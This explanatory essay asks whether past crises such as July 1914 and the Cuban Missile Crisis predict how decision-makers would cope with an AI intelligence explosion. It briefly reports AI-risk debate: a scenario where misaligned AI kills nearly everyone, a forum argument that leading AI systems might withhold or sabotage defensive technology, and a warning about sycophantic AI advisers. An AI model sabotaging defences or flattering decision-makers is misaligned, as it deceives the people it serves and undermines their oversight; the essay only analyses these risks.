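# Past Crisis Overload as Evidence About an Intelligence Explosion When AI Also Changes the Responders

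## Why are past crises used to predict how society would cope with an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and then technology generally, so that decades of progress happen in years or less. AI systems help design their successors, which do more of the design work and do it better, so progress speeds up with each round. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term more narrowly, for years of AI progress happening in months or less. They think the productivity gains needed to start one have not yet arrived but are probably close. They cite, among other evidence, the AI company Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

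How people would cope with an intelligence explosion is a separate question from whether one will happen. Three terms are useful for discussing it. The driver is the technology or event that produces a set of challenges, in this case advanced AI. The responders are the people and institutions that must notice those challenges, judge them and act: leaders, advisers, agencies, legislatures, courts and media. Overload occurs when decisions arrive faster than responders can handle them well, so that delay or error increases.

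Nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion, so writers who want to predict how responders would cope look to past crises in which governments had too much to decide in too little time, above all the July Crisis of 1914 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the fullest argument of this kind.

### A century in ten years

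MacAskill and Moorhouse start by forecasting that total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has once AI's contribution rivals that of humans. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold over that decade, or about double every year. Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think progress at that pace or faster is more likely than not.

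To illustrate such a pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The first atomic bomb test comes some 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. The world has more than one nuclear close call a year.

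The Cuban Missile Crisis, the October 1962 confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, lasted thirteen days. If it had lasted 31 hours, President John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatum. The captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on board, would have had less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

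On its own, this only illustrates scale, though it will alarm readers who already think that haste leads to bad decisions. For evidence that the outcome would have changed, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a remark by someone who was there.

### Robert Kennedy's twenty-four hours

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the secret White House deliberations. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote him as believing that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. In the original sentence, from his posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), he imagined that the group had had only twenty-four hours *and* that its deliberations had been public. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote only the part about time. The omission matters because, on Kennedy's account, the group needed privacy as well as days, and having less time is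 only one way it could have lost what it needed.

Kennedy goes on to write in his memoir that in most great crises leaders do have such time, "perhaps surprisingly". But he thought a president also needs advisers who disagree, and he had often watched advisers adapt their opinions to what the president wished to hear. Before the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, the president's advisers had been virtually unanimous.

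Robert Kennedy's personal files offer some support for the remark. Drawing on them, the political scientist Graham Allison reports in *50 Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother, if forced to decide in the first 48 hours, would have chosen an air strike on the missile sites followed by an invasion. This makes the claim more specific, but it comes from the same witness. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), an article in the journal *American Diplomacy*, traces the heroic view of his part in the crisis back to his own memoir. The article disputes his role rather than the effect of time pressure, but he looked back on the deliberations with pride, which gave him some reason to credit them with the result.

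Another detail in the memoir fits poorly with dividing every duration by ten. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, Robert Kennedy and the presidential aide Ted Sorensen left the meeting and drafted the reply to Khrushchev in forty-five minutes, which the president then refined and signed. So one of the decisive steps was already quick, though many days of argument had presumably prepared for it. The remark is decent evidence that one group of responders benefited from time, but it doesn't establish a general rate at which decisions get worse as time gets shorter.

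### Asymmetric acceleration

If every process in history ran ten times faster, including people's thinking, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point, and their argument depends on it. The danger comes from what does not speed up. They use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for cases where technology moves faster while something else keeps its old pace, which has the same effect as slowing that other thing down.

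They put human thought, conversation and learning on the slow side, along with institutions that run on fixed schedules. Their example, in a footnote, is the American approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 calendar days' notice of such meetings.

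This leads to a second picture, which they treat as equivalent to the first. The century keeps its normal length, with all its inventions in their usual places, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is a tenth of a waking day of sixteen hours and forty minutes. People would have a tenth of the time to understand the same events.

The figure holds only if people get no faster, as the thought experiment assumes. If AI help let them absorb news and reach decisions twice as quickly, they would have the equivalent of three hours and twenty minutes a day, which is still very little. A tenfold gain would give them back the whole day. The result therefore depends on how much the responders speed up.

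MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that superintelligent AI advisers "might help significantly". But they argue that the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making, and that institutions could no longer learn by trial and error over a human lifetime, as they usually have. They say fast progress would bring distinctive problems, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but they don't say it would be worse overall than slow progress.

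In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host suggested to MacAskill that in such a decade Congress might work in shifts around the clock. MacAskill doubted that this would come close to what was needed. He expected AI advice to spread quickly through companies and much more slowly through government. Asked how the real case would differ from the thought experiment, he said the most important difference was that science would advance unevenly. Mathematics, for example, could move quickly while drug trials remained slow. That is a difference in what drives the crisis. A change in the responders is at least as important, because the prediction is that their response will lag.

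### The inference, step by step

Set out as premises, the argument from past crises to an intelligence explosion looks like this:

1. Advanced AI would bring serious, hard-to-reverse decisions in much quicker succession than earlier drivers did.
2. In past crises, responders with too little time or too many problems delayed more or erred more.
3. The responders in an intelligence explosion will have about the same speed, capacity and weaknesses as the responders in those past crises.
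4. Therefore an intelligence explosion would overload them.

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology. Premise 2 is a claim about history, covering both single crises and multi-crisis periods, when the same responders face several serious crises at once. Premise 3 is the fixed-responder assumption. Writers seldom state it as a premise, perhaps because it is harmless in most uses of history. Someone who studies 1914 to learn about 1962 can assume that ministers in both years needed sleep, read at about the same speed and disagreed with their generals. The assumption is much less safe with AI, because AI is both the driver and a technology for doing the responders' kind of work.

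Given their concession, MacAskill and Moorhouse need only a weaker version of premise 3, in which responders improve but the driver outpaces them. This version is more plausible but harder to support with evidence from past crises. The strong version would let a historian apply past failures directly, whereas the weaker one makes the conclusion depend on how much faster the driver changes than the responders improve. The crises of the last century can't be used to estimate that difference, because nobody in them had AI advisers.

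Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a closely related objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one branch of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Buterin criticised the scenario for giving the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's capabilities roughly where they are, even though the world in the story can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can install air filters and virus sensors in buildings. Similarly, he argued that a person facing a superhuman persuader should have a slightly weaker AI on their own side, and he noted that many politicians and civil servants were already comfortable consulting several AIs.

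Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where commenters disagreed mainly about whether defensive AI would keep ahead of harmful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis if defense should keep ahead. Abram Demski pointed out that in the scenario AI systems would develop the defensive technology, and the best of them would be allied against humanity and could withhold it or build it badly. Tom Davidson was closer to Buterin. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose, but Davidson thought six months was tolerable because an AI takeover would also have to wait years for physical infrastructure.

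The dispute was about takeover, which is a harsher test than overload. But it shows that dropping the assumption that AI leaves responders unchanged does not by itself improve the outlook. Past crises are too gloomy a guide if AI helps the responders, but too hopeful if it misleads them or they come to depend on systems that fail when needed.

### Where AI could change the responders

An AI adviser can read a great deal and answer in seconds, which eases the shortage of time, and it might also provide dissent that human advisers don't. After the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy proposed that somebody play devil's advocate whenever nobody spoke against a plan. A president could give that job at any hour to an AI system, which would have no career to protect. How well it did the job would depend on how its makers had trained it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI advisers could be sycophantic.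 A leader who relied on a sycophantic one might do worse than President Kennedy did. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology.

**Bureaucracies.** Chan and colleagues want governments to build AI into their policy processes, partly to shorten response times. That could take weeks out of drafting and analysis, but a legally required 15-day notice period would still take 15 days until someone changed the rule. Automation could also remove slow human officials who are able to object, as Arkhipov did on his submarine. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation someone needs to seize power. Without that check, a state would be more dangerous in a crisis than the older cases suggest.

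**Media.** The part of Robert Kennedy's sentence about publicity matters here, because his group argued in private for days. Leaders facing a public stirred up by machine-written persuasion may not get days of private debate, however good their advice. On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on reasoning to be positive overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But they also fear that people surrounded by skilful AI arguments might stop listening to any argument, even a sound one.

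The compressed century assumes that the driver sets the pace of events. But in a confrontation, each side's replies also help set the pace for the other. If one government can analyse a threat and answer it within minutes, its rival may feel it has to do the same, and both could end up with faster staff work but no more time to think. Governments could also act on the pace directly, and Chan and colleagues suggest that they consider limiting how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period.

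The balance between attack and defence will differ by threat. Chan and colleagues argue that in cybersecurity, both could move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. They expect a mismatch with disease. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine needs a factory, a supply chain and someone to give each injection. Past epidemics may therefore remain a fair guide to how vaccines are made and delivered, even if the ministers in charge have AI advisers.

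## What does the historical evidence of overload show, and what did it hold fixed?

Most of the research on how leaders decide under pressure comes from political scientists working between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly with American military funding. They wanted to know whether governments could get through a nuclear confrontation without blundering into war. Their results are the main support for the historical premise in the argument from past crises to an intelligence explosion.

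Nearly all studies of past overload examined one crisis at a time. Research on several crises at once is newer, and there is much less of it. In all of this work, the responders had the staff, procedures and reading speed of their day, so every finding depends on some property of the responders that stayed constant. That property differs from study to study, and AI could change some of these properties much more easily than others.

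### Five governments in July 1914

The political scientist Ole Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, looked for the effects of stress in the messages that European leaders exchanged during the July Crisis. He used the published diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, France, Britain, Germany and Russia. Coders recorded how often leaders mentioned time as a factor in their decisions and how they described the options open to themselves, their allies and their enemies. Holsti also tracked the flow of messages. The coders' reliability score was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

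His first hypothesis was that as stress rises, leaders treat time as more important and worry more about the immediate future than the distant one. To test most of his hypotheses, he divided the documents into twelve periods with about the same amount of text, so the early periods covered many days and the last ones very few. He then ranked the periods, for example by how often leaders mentioned time, and checked whether those from 29 July to 4 August ranked above those up to 28 July. The test counts how often a period from the earlier group outranks one from the later group, so a low count means the later periods mostly ranked higher.

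Alexander George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, quotes Holsti's later summary of the findings. As stress rose, the volume of communication grew enormously, and leaders often disregarded information that didn't fit their expectations. They felt more pressed for time and focused on immediate consequences over distant ones. They also saw their own and their allies' options shrinking, but believed their adversaries were relatively free to choose. Kaiser Wilhelm II, for instance, told Tsar Nicholas II that the tsar could still avert the disaster.

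Leaders may claim to have no choice for tactical reasons. Holsti checked for this by looking at documents meant only for circulation inside each government, and found that they did not differ materially from the rest. A more basic weakness is that all twelve periods come from one crisis. Holsti also cited a contrary view from the sociologist Theodore Abel, who argued in 1941 that governments decide on war by calculation, long before the fighting starts. If Abel was right about 1914, the important decisions came before the rush of late July, so the rush didn't cause them.

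One of Holsti's hypotheses on communication required a quantitative definition of "overload", and he wrote in a footnote that he had discussed how to define it but had not resolved the problem. He could show that leaders had more messages to deal with and felt more hurried. But he measured neither backlogs nor error rates, so he could not show that they were overloaded.

His notes do include a plausible example of an error. On 25 July the tsar approved a list of forces to mobilize against Austria-Hungary and added "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilizing the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. The Kaiser, who apparently felt threatened, then cited Russian torpedo boats in the Baltic when he refused to leave his fleet in Norway. The tsar's addition looks like the kind of slip busy people make, although it came several days before the week Holsti treated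 as the most stressful.

Two constraints on the responders stayed constant throughout. The telegraph carried messages quickly between capitals, but people still had to draft, read and weigh each one. The armies also had fixed mobilization plans. Russian generals opposed mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, replied that an army of a million men "cannot be improvised". Faster reading would not have made these plans more flexible. Holsti added that no country in 1914 could deliver a sudden crippling blow, though leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. Some of the time pressure therefore came from these beliefs.

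### The comparison with October 1962

Studying one war cannot show that haste causes bad decisions, because there is no crisis that ended well to compare it with. After publishing his paper on 1914, Holsti compared that crisis with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, looking at time pressure, policy options and communication in both. American officials in 1962 also had a deadline, since the Soviet missiles in Cuba would soon be ready to fire. But they argued for days and settled on a blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to reply.

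Kennedy and his advisers in 1962 thought no faster than the ministers of 1914, yet their crisis ended without war, so the fixed speed of human thought is not enough by itself to produce disaster. The difference could be due to how the Kennedy group organised its discussions, the absence of anything like the 1914 mobilization plans, or the fear of nuclear war. Two cases can't separate these explanations, but they do show that responders with the same human limits can have very different amounts of usable time.

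### Stress in people, groups and organisations

George's review, written for a volume on the medical implications of nuclear war, covers the psychology behind such comparisons. In laboratory research, performance generally follows an inverted U as stress rises. It improves at first, because a mild threat makes people more alert and more willing to look for information, then gets worse past some threshold. People under acute stress overlook important parts of the situation, fall back on familiar solutions, stop looking for information too early and pay less attention to side effects.

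George warned that this curve has limited practical value for judging leaders. Its shape differs from person to person, and even for the same person, the threshold varies with the task and the circumstances. Working in a group also changes the threshold, depending on the group's members and leadership. Most of the experimental subjects were students, often working alone on simpler problems than a head of government faces.

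The inverted U is also very hard to refute with historical cases. Historians have no direct measure of how much stress a leader felt, so, as George noted, they cannot easily tell moderate stress from acute stress. One can therefore say that a government's stress was moderate if it performed well and acute if it performed badly.

George's review divides policymaking into three levels: the individual, the small group of advisers, and the larger organisation. Each level can create problems for the others or make up for them. This division is the part of the review most relevant to changing the responders.

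Individuals do sometimes fail. Stalin evidently suffered a temporary depression after the German invasion in 1941, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. A high Kennedy administration official told George in 1984 that two important members of the president's advisory group had been unable to cope during the missile crisis and had become quite passive. But their condition was easy to see, and others took over their duties, so the group still worked.

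Groups have their own weaknesses. George discussed the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group relieve their anxiety by agreeing with each other and stop testing their ideas. Robert Kennedy had favoured devil's advocates as a remedy, but George doubted that they had worked well in recent American foreign policy.

Organisations can benefit from a crisis, because the urgency sometimes overcomes rigid procedures and internal rivalries and makes officials search more widely for information. George made an exception for crises that leave too little time.

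This literature mainly held the human being fixed, including the time a person needs to recover from a shock. When Chinese forces entered the Korean War, President Harry Truman first blamed his Republican opponents and only then began to deal with the crisis. George thought such a first reaction did no lasting harm if there was time to get over it, which a sudden crisis may not allow. Groups and organisations were less fixed, since their leaders could reorganise them.

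### Israel in 1967 and 1973

Michael Brecher ran a more systematic test in *State Behavior in International Crisis* (1979), an article reprinted in Arjen Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). He took 23 hypotheses about crisis behaviour that earlier researchers had derived from 1914, the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the Cuban missile crisis, and checked them against Israel's conduct in two other crises, before and during the wars of 1967 and 1973. He divided each crisis into phases of rising and falling stress. He and another specialist then coded more than fifty Israeli decisions for features such as cost, importance and novelty, and on average they agreed on 85% of their judgments.

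Israel's behaviour supported 17 of the 23 hypotheses. As the pressure rose, leaders felt a greater need for information, more of it reached the top of the government, and they relied more on improvised channels of communication. Holsti had proposed this pattern from his comparison of 1914 with 1962. Leaders also became more concerned with the immediate future.

The six failed hypotheses matter more for the question of overload. Three were about how decisions are organised, and they failed because Israel did not consistently centralise its decisions, shrink its decision groups or turn to temporary ones. The other three were that leaders under stress choose before they have processed enough information, that their choices become less correct as time pressure rises, and that they assess consequences inadequately. Israel's behaviour did not match these three in at least one of the two crises.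 The pressure clearly changed how the Israeli government worked, but Brecher did not find the consistent drop in the quality of its choices that the overload argument depends on.

That result conflicts with an earlier review for the US Defense Department's research agency. In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) condensed more than a hundred studies into 81 propositions and judged that research had substantiated fifteen areas. They found, among the most important of these, that greater time pressure leads people to consider fewer alternatives, decide before they need to and choose wrongly more often. But their standard was modest, since they required only two or more sound studies and could accept a proposition without evidence from real decisions if it seemed "intuitively applicable". They also listed nineteen unresolved areas, including where the threshold on the stress curve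 lies and how groups adjust to information overload.

Brecher's negative results are limited because they come from one country unusually experienced in war, and because it is hard to say which choice was correct in a crisis that happened only once. Still, he tested the claims on real governments, and the claims that failed were those most closely related to overload.

One detail in his tables is evidence against overload. In the calmest phase of the 1973 crisis, between 26 September and 4 October, Israeli leaders put off further discussion of the threat until 7 October. They gave the decision little importance and made it partly because of a "rooted belief". Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The leaders had time they didn't use, and the delay seems to have come from complacency. A faster adviser might not have helped them unless it could also have weakened the belief.

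Brecher, drawing on earlier work by the political scientist James Robinson, also described time pressure as the time available compared with the time needed. Leaders who have 48 hours to resolve a problem are under little pressure if they need 24, but they don't have enough time if they need 96. The historical studies treated the time needed as a fact about the problem, but it also depends on the responders. If AI cut the time they needed from 96 hours to 24, the pressure would ease even if the deadline stayed the same.

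### Several crises at once

An intelligence explosion would probably produce many challenges at once, so evidence from periods with several crises ought to be the most relevant, but there is little of it. George's review has only a few lines on the subject. He wrote that frequent or perpetual crises can harm an organisation's search for information, even though a single crisis may improve it. The more often crises come, the more likely officials are to apply ready-made plans mechanically, because they have no time to adapt them.

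The best statistical evidence comes from economics and concerns whether anyone notices a problem. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American network news covered around 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief to 19%. Severe disasters get more coverage and more aid, so a simple correlation between the two would show little about whether coverage leads to relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at what else was in the news, such as the Olympics, because those events don't affect how badly disaster victims need help.

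They measured competing news in two ways. One was whether the Olympic Games took place just after the disaster. The other, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical network broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the forty days after the disaster. A 2.4-minute increase in news pressure reduced the chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 3. Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to bring relief.

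Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a disaster at the time of greatest news pressure had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day.

Most disasters were either certain to get relief or certain not to, regardless of news coverage. On average, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which the networks covered only when there was little other news, the estimated increase was close to 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

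This is stronger causal evidence than anything in the crisis studies, but it is about a different kind of failure. Nothing suggests that ambassadors were too busy during the Olympics to declare disasters. To check whether big political stories might have distracted officials directly, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of cases in each year with the highest news pressure. Their estimates stayed about as large but became less certain. The bottleneck therefore seems to have been the evening news, which lasted half an hour on three of the four networks.

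The networks exceeded that limit once, on 11 September 2001, when they abandoned the half-hour format and the measure of news pressure jumped to 90 minutes. Eisensee and Strömberg left the day out of their data because their measure assumed a broadcast of normal length. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means the study excludes the one occasion when the responders changed their capacity to fit the event.

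News of one crisis doesn't always displace news of another. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" but found that a disaster was around 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days.

More room for news might not spread attention according to need. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, far more news than four evening broadcasts carry. Coverage still rose most for earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and much less for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. They did not test whether other news crowds out disasters, but their results suggest that some of the bias comes from what editors and readers find interesting, which a longer broadcast wouldn't change.

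The evidence of overload among responders is mostly testimony. For *Multiple Simultaneous Disasters as a Complex Challenge to Disaster Management*, Shultz and Son (2025) interviewed nine very experienced professionals who had dealt with simultaneous disasters in the United States over the past three decades. They described shortages of staff and equipment, and difficulty deciding where to send what they had. They also described a lack of unified command, incompatible rules between jurisdictions, inconsistent terminology and people who kept information to themselves.

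Only the shortages are overload in the sense of too much work for too few people. The other complaints are about organisations that worked together poorly, which would cause trouble in a single large disaster too. With nine interviews and no comparison group of single disasters, we can't tell how much worse the simultaneous ones were. The interviewees said they coped by borrowing staff and equipment through mutual aid agreements, using civilian resources and better information technology, and appointing liaison officers. Mutual aid depends on other regions having staff and equipment to spare, so it would help less if every region faced the same surge.

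### How far to trust the record

The cases are few, and most are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did. July 1914 ended in a world war, but the same great powers, with similar ministries and the same telegraph, had got through the Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13 without one. A study that starts from 1914 leaves those earlier crises out. Holsti wrote that if the pattern of 1914 turned up in only one crisis in ten, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses, though with modern weapons nobody should feel reassured. Similarly, one failure in ten would be a poor basis for predicting that an intelligence explosion would overwhelm society, but it could still be an unacceptable risk if the decisions were frequent and hard to reverse.

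Hermann (1969) complained that most studies of crises gave a reasonable account of one event but added little to knowledge of crises in general. The Cuban missile crisis is probably the worst example. James Nathan, in *The Missile Crisis*, called it a misleading model from which people had drawn general lessons, including that crises are manageable. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, historians have replaced the early picture of brilliant leadership with one of a dangerous draw, reached after miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck. Michael Dobbs argued in *One Minute to Midnight* that the real danger came from unpredictable events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled. If so, the extra days of discussion explain less of the peaceful ending than Robert Kennedy thought.

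Governments also handled some crises well. George cited detailed case studies of the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and American decisions in the Middle East in 1958, 1970 and 1973, among others, which found that the quality of decision-making often improved or stayed acceptable. He also noted that American and Soviet forces had not fought each other in any of the two countries' diplomatic confrontations. He credited this mainly to fear of nuclear war, but also to rules of prudence. Both sides had learned these rules from experience over forty years, so the responders did change between crises, but slowly.

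Researchers on disasters and public emergencies are more pessimistic. In a chapter of the collection that reprinted Brecher's article, Boin and two co-authors wrote that crisis managers show recurring failures and "very few success stories". The managers had too much useless data and too little of what they needed, and small crisis teams far from the events held the power to decide. The disagreement may partly reflect which cases people examine. Official inquiries follow disasters, and Boin, Kuipers and Overdijk (2013) observed in *Leadership in Times of Crisis* that political inquiries tend to concentrate on finding failures.

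Bad outcomes are weak evidence of overload. Boin and his colleagues noted that the damage depends on how large, fast and predictable the threat was, and on the resources available for recovery. The terrible suffering in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 doesn't show that everyone involved in the response failed. Boin and his colleagues proposed judging leaders by how well they carried out ten tasks, such as recognising a threat early, making sense of it and coordinating the response. They called the academic evidence that leadership matters in crises "impressionistic at best".

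None of these crisis studies tested overload directly by counting the decisions that arrived, how long each one waited and how many went wrong, then checking whether delay and error rose with the load. They give good reason to expect hurried leaders to focus on the near future and to see fewer options for themselves. They give weaker reason to expect worse choices, since the most direct test of this didn't consistently find them. When several crises happen at once, there is solid evidence that they crowd each other out of the news, but only anecdotal evidence that they do the same to the attention of the people managing them.

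The table lists what each study held fixed, a first step in judging whether its finding would still hold if the responders changed.

| Source | Finding | Mechanism | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holsti on 1914 | Leaders focused on the near future and saw their own options shrink | Threat and haste narrow what people attend to | Human attention |
| Holsti on 1914 | Message traffic grew enormously | Moves by one government prompted messages from the others | Message handling: people drafted and read every telegram |
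| Holsti on 1914 | Generals resisted late changes of plan | Armies had no alternative plans ready | Institutional calendar: mobilization timetables |
| George | Moderate stress can help and acute stress harms, but colleagues can cover for each other | Alertness gives way to rigid thinking | Human attention and recovery time |
| Brecher on 1967 and 1973 | Leaders sought more information, without consistently worse choices | Stress changes how a government searches and consults | Human attention: the time leaders needed to reach a decision |
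| Eisensee and Strömberg | Disasters received less relief when other news was plentiful | Stories competed for a short broadcast | News space |
| Shultz and Son | Teams lacked staff and unified command | Several disasters drew on the same people | Staff numbers, except where mutual aid added to them |

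## When can a finding about past responders be applied to changed ones?

Using findings about past overload to predict how AI-assisted responders would cope requires a reason to think that the differences between past responders and AI-assisted ones don't matter, or a way to correct for them. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a treatment in one city and want to know what it would do in another. The question of whether a causal finding from one setting validly applies to another, and with what adjustment, is called transportability.

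Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give conditions under which a finding from one population can be applied to another. They observed that earlier writers mostly listed threats, or things that might go wrong, and rarely stated the assumptions that would make the transfer valid. Because citing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Writers on the intelligence explosion have likewise mostly left unstated their assumption that responders stay the same.

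### Marking where two settings differ

The method begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A simple diagram for overload has three variables: the load on the responders (x), their capacity (z), and whether they fail (y). Arrows run from x and z to y because both affect the chance of failure.

To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim add square nodes labelled S to a causal diagram and call the result a selection diagram. An arrow from S to a variable means that the process behind that variable may differ between the settings. The missing arrows matter most, because each one is an assumption that the process is the same in both. If S points to every variable, the settings share nothing reliable, and an experiment in one can't support conclusions about the other.

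Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. An arrow runs from S to age, because the cities differ in age. No arrow runs from S to the outcome, which amounts to assuming that New Yorkers respond to the treatment just as Angelenos of the same age do. Researchers can then take the results for each age group in Los Angeles and average them using New York's mix of ages. In symbols:

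P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

P refers to the setting of the study and P* to the new setting, and the sum runs over all values of z. The notation do(x) means that someone sets x instead of observing it. P(y|do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y among people in the study with trait z when the experimenter sets x, and P*(z) is the share of people in the new setting who have that trait.

The formula is valid if researchers have measured z, x does not change z, and z is what Pearl and Bareinboim call S-admissible. For responders, S-admissibility means roughly that once you know their capacity and load, also knowing their era does not improve your estimate of their chance of failure.

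### A worked example

Suppose historians have sorted past responders by capacity. In this example, which uses invented numbers, responders with low capacity failed 60% of the time under heavy load, those with medium capacity 30% and those with high capacity 10%. Half of all past responders had low capacity, 40% had medium and 10% had high. The overall failure rate is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%, or 43%.

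Now suppose AI raises capacity, so that 10% of future responders have low capacity, 30% have medium and 60% high. If responders at each level fail as often as they did in the past, the overall failure rate falls to 0.1 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%, or 21%. This is half the earlier prediction, based on the same historical evidence.

Applying the 43% directly to the future requires the strong form of the fixed-responder assumption. Reweighting requires only the weaker assumption that a responder of a given capacity is as likely to fail as before.

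### Where reweighting goes wrong

That weaker assumption can also be false. Faster rivals or machine-written persuasion might make a crisis harder to handle at any level of capacity. In the diagram, S would then point to y, because the mechanism that produces failure has changed. If the failure rate of high-capacity responders rose from 10% to 40%, the overall rate would be 39%, nearly as bad as in the past, despite the much better mix of responders. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the rates are out of date. Estimating the new rates would require observing the new responders.

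Reweighting also fails if z only stands in for the trait that matters. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) illustrates this by replacing age with language skills. The skills have no effect on the treatment or its outcome, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire these skills at a different age than Angelenos do, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills may be decades apart in age and respond differently. Historians could make the same mistake with the number of analysts in an agency. In 1962 a large staff was a reasonable sign that an agency could handle a lot of material, but an agency with a small staff and good AI tools might handle just as much.

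The load can also change the responders. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula is wrong when the treatment affects z, as when a drug changes a biological marker that in turn affects the disease. The right weights are then the shares of people at each level of z *after* treatment. Suppose the mix of 10%, 30% and 60% describes future responders on a quiet day. In an emergency they all turn to the same AI services, which slow down, and half of the high-capacity responders drop to medium. The mix becomes 10%, 60% and 30%, and the failure rate is 27% instead of 21%, provided that historians also recorded past responders' capacity during the crisis and not before it.

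In an intelligence explosion, the load on responders and their capacity would almost unavoidably change together, because AI would both drive the load and be the responders' tool. The combined effect might be more overload or less.

The formula also requires experimental results, which the historical data can't supply because nobody has ever assigned crises to governments at random. Badly run governments may get into more crises and also handle them worse, in which case the raw failure rates overstate the harm from load. The study of disaster relief during the Olympics comes closest to an experiment, but it measures how relief depended on news coverage when evening broadcasts were short. Its causal evidence is good for that setting, but a world with unlimited news space might still need an arrow from S to the outcome.

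### Responders nobody has observed

The calculations so far assume that future responders resemble some group in the historical record. Suppose instead that half of them are of a kind nobody has observed, while 5% have low capacity, 15% medium and 30% high. The familiar half contributes 0.05 × 60% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.3 × 10%, or 10.5 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. The unobserved half could contribute between 0 points, if they never fail, and 50, if they always do.

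| Capacity | Failure rate under heavy load | Historical mix | Future mix of familiar kinds | Future mix, half of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 10% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| New kind | Unknown | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **43%** | **21%** | **10.5% to 60.5%** |

The range includes both the historical 43% and the more hopeful 21%, so the evidence no longer favours either. The width of the range equals the share of responders of the new kind. Studying a thousand more telegraph-era cabinets would make the first three failure rates more precise, but the range would still be 50 points wide. The lack of overlap between past and future responders is therefore the central difficulty, since more or better history would reduce most other problems with the record, such as small samples and vague measures.

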